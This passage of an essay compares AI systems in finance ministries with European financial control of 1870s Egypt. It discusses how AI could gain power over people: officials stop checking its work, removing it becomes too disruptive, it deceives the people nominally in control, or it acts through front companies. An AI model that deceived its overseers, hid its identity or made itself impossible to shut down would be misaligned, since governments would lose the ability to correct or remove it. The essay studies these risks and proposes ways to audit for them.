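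An invented tax office shows how quickly the problem could grow. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 payments a month and the staff can check 9,000. After two years the unchecked payments number:

24 × (10,000 − 9,000) = 24,000

Even if no new payments arrived, the staff would need nearly three months to clear the backlog. If the office then halves its staff because the system has worked well, those who remain can check only 4,500 payments a month. Clearing the backlog would then take more than five months with no new payments. If payments kept arriving, the backlog would grow by 5,500 a month instead of 1,000.

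The word "debt" is misleading in one respect, because Ismail's bondholders had claims against him when he stopped paying in 1876, but nobody acquires a claim when a tax office loses track of its own decisions. Influence might pass to whoever still understood the accounts, which could be the AI, its supplier or a retired official. Unchecked work is also often harmless, as with the calculators that offices have trusted for decades. Auditors could measure the danger by asking officials each year to explain a sample of decisions without the AI's help.

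### AI inside the finance ministry

Macmillan's *Western Penetration of Egypt*, a textbook chapter, dates the start of European rule in Egypt to the appointment of British and French commissioners. That seems too early, since Ismail could still dismiss his European ministers in 1879, but he lost his throne for doing so. It is therefore useful to ask, of any AI in a finance ministry, what would happen to a government that removed it.

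Governments have already used AI systems in public finance and have been able to remove them. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take charge of public procurement. Diella had a ministerial title, as Rivers Wilson did in Egypt, but Rama remained responsible for it, and no foreign power would have deposed him for switching it off.

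The DOGE staff who gained access to the US Treasury's payment systems in early 2025 were people acting on a president's authority, whereas Wilson and Baring had foreign governments behind them. That difference limits the comparison, though the access may make DOGE seem a closer match.

An AI controller might instead be hard to remove because removing it would be too disruptive. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to large banks, which regulators have the legal power to close but in practice rescue. It also cites the Border Gateway Protocol, the rules that direct traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers designed it in 1989 without built-in security, and nobody can switch it off to install a replacement. These examples are convincing for infrastructure, but the paper's AI example is weaker. OpenAI tried to withdraw a popular model, GPT-4o, and restored it after users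 protested, but this was a business decision that the company remained free to reverse.

An AI controller that had kept the books for ten years could have an advantage over Baring, because it would combine his position with the inside knowledge of a local official such as Ismail Sadiq. On the other hand, European officials eventually made Egypt's accounts clearer, and an AI might do the same for a treasury that now runs on old software and spreadsheets.

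It would be a warning sign if officials almost never rejected the AI's recommendations. But a fall in rejections from one in twenty to one in a thousand could mean either that the system had improved or that the officials had stopped checking. Auditors could tell which by planting errors and counting how many the officials caught.

### Revolt without an army

Resistance to AI has begun at an earlier stage than resistance to European control did. Egyptian officers and landowners turned against the Europeans after losing pay and tax privileges, whereas American legislators are banning AI from owning property before any AI owns some. Acting early is easier because nobody depends on these property rights yet. But legislators may also be acting on poor information about what AI systems will be like, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers.

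If AI controllers did cause hardship, people might blame officials instead. Egyptians could see the Europeans in their ministries, but a taxpayer who receives an unfair demand sees only the tax office's name on the letter. Dutch parents blamed officials and ministers. Anger at officials could also increase reliance on AI, since Rama presented Diella as a remedy for corruption in public contracts. The European commission of inquiry had used Egyptians' justified complaints about Ismail in a similar way.

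Revolt led to conquest in 1882 because Britain had an army to send. No AI system has an army, so a government facing a popular movement against an AI controller could remove it and accept the consequences. A state might act for the company that supplied the AI, but people would then be in charge. An AI could also benefit if soldiers could no longer operate without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists military dependence on automation among the ways humans could lose control. Exercises could test for this dependence by having commanders carry out orders with the AI disconnected.

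### Lender or controller

The controller version fits present AI systems much better, because it requires only that an AI do useful work and that people gradually stop checking it. The lender version requires an AI with its own capital and enforceable claims, and present systems seem to have neither.

It is less clear how an AI controller would gain power over the people it served. *AI Deception* (2023) warned that AI systems might systematically deceive the people nominally in control, leaving them "mere figureheads". *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a loss of control through many small decisions that each save time or money. Egypt looks more like the second account, since the Khedives signed the decrees that gave Europeans their powers. But there was some deception too. Colvin supervised Egypt's finances while also reporting on the Egyptians who opposed him. An AI that recommended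 spending and reported on the results would have the same conflict of roles, even if it had no aims of its own.

In a third version, which fits the evidence from 2026 better still, the outsider is the company that supplies the AI, and the AI is its clerk. The company has capital, can sue a government and can ask its home state for help. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It finds that companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments as a product, and it uses the history of American and British oil companies in the Middle East to examine what new vulnerabilities the buyers may be accepting. This version is about the power of people and firms, so it offers little evidence that AI systems would take control themselves. It could turn into the controller version if the company's staff stopped understanding what their system did.

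### Navies, identities, rivals and copies

The European creditors' home countries already had navies when lending to Egypt began. AI systems have no such force, which makes economic control harder for them because a government that changes its mind has less to fear. But foreign financial control often worked without an invasion. Greece and the Ottoman Empire accepted it partly because they wanted to borrow again, and a government that wanted to keep an AI's services might comply for a similar reason. Both states stayed independent, however, so their experience is better evidence for lasting influence than for takeover.

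Ismail also knew who his creditors were, though this did not save him. He could meet Goschen or Baring and find out which governments supported them. An AI's owner or purpose may be much harder to identify, which could help a misaligned system act through false names or front companies. At present, this uncertainty seems to hold AI agents back more than it helps them. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a conflict between banks' duty to identify customers and the internet's norms of privacy. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents that could already pay with digital currency. Better identity checks would make hidden owners easier to catch, but they would also let many more agents into the economy.

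Rival creditors limited one another's power, as when Britain and Italy opposed France's attempt to take sole control of Tunisia's finances in 1868. Competing AI systems might similarly expose each other's errors, which would make it harder for any one of them to take control. But Britain later dropped its opposition in return for French acceptance of Britain's position in Cyprus, so such a check lasts only while the rivals want different things. Rivalry among governments could also protect an AI system. Ministers might keep a system they distrusted for fear of falling behind a country that kept its own, much as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes rival powers propping up the sultan.

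An AI can be shut down, whereas Ismail could not shut down the Caisse. This makes economic control by AI harder, unless shutting the system down would stop pensions and tax collection, or copies were running elsewhere. Copying mostly helps the AI, because one successful system could work in every ministry at once, while a British adviser in Cairo could be in only one at a time. AI Frontiers also warns that if AI systems could vote, a single company could create enormous numbers of digital voters.

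Copies are easier to test than people, since an auditor can give the same system a thousand false invoices before a treasury relies on it. But they are poor checks on each other. Suppose a system misses 5 per cent of fraudulent payments. If a second system makes its mistakes independently and misses the same proportion, the share that gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent

If the second system is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the share is still 5 per cent. A treasury would do better to buy its checking system from a different company, though two systems trained on similar data might still miss many of the same frauds.
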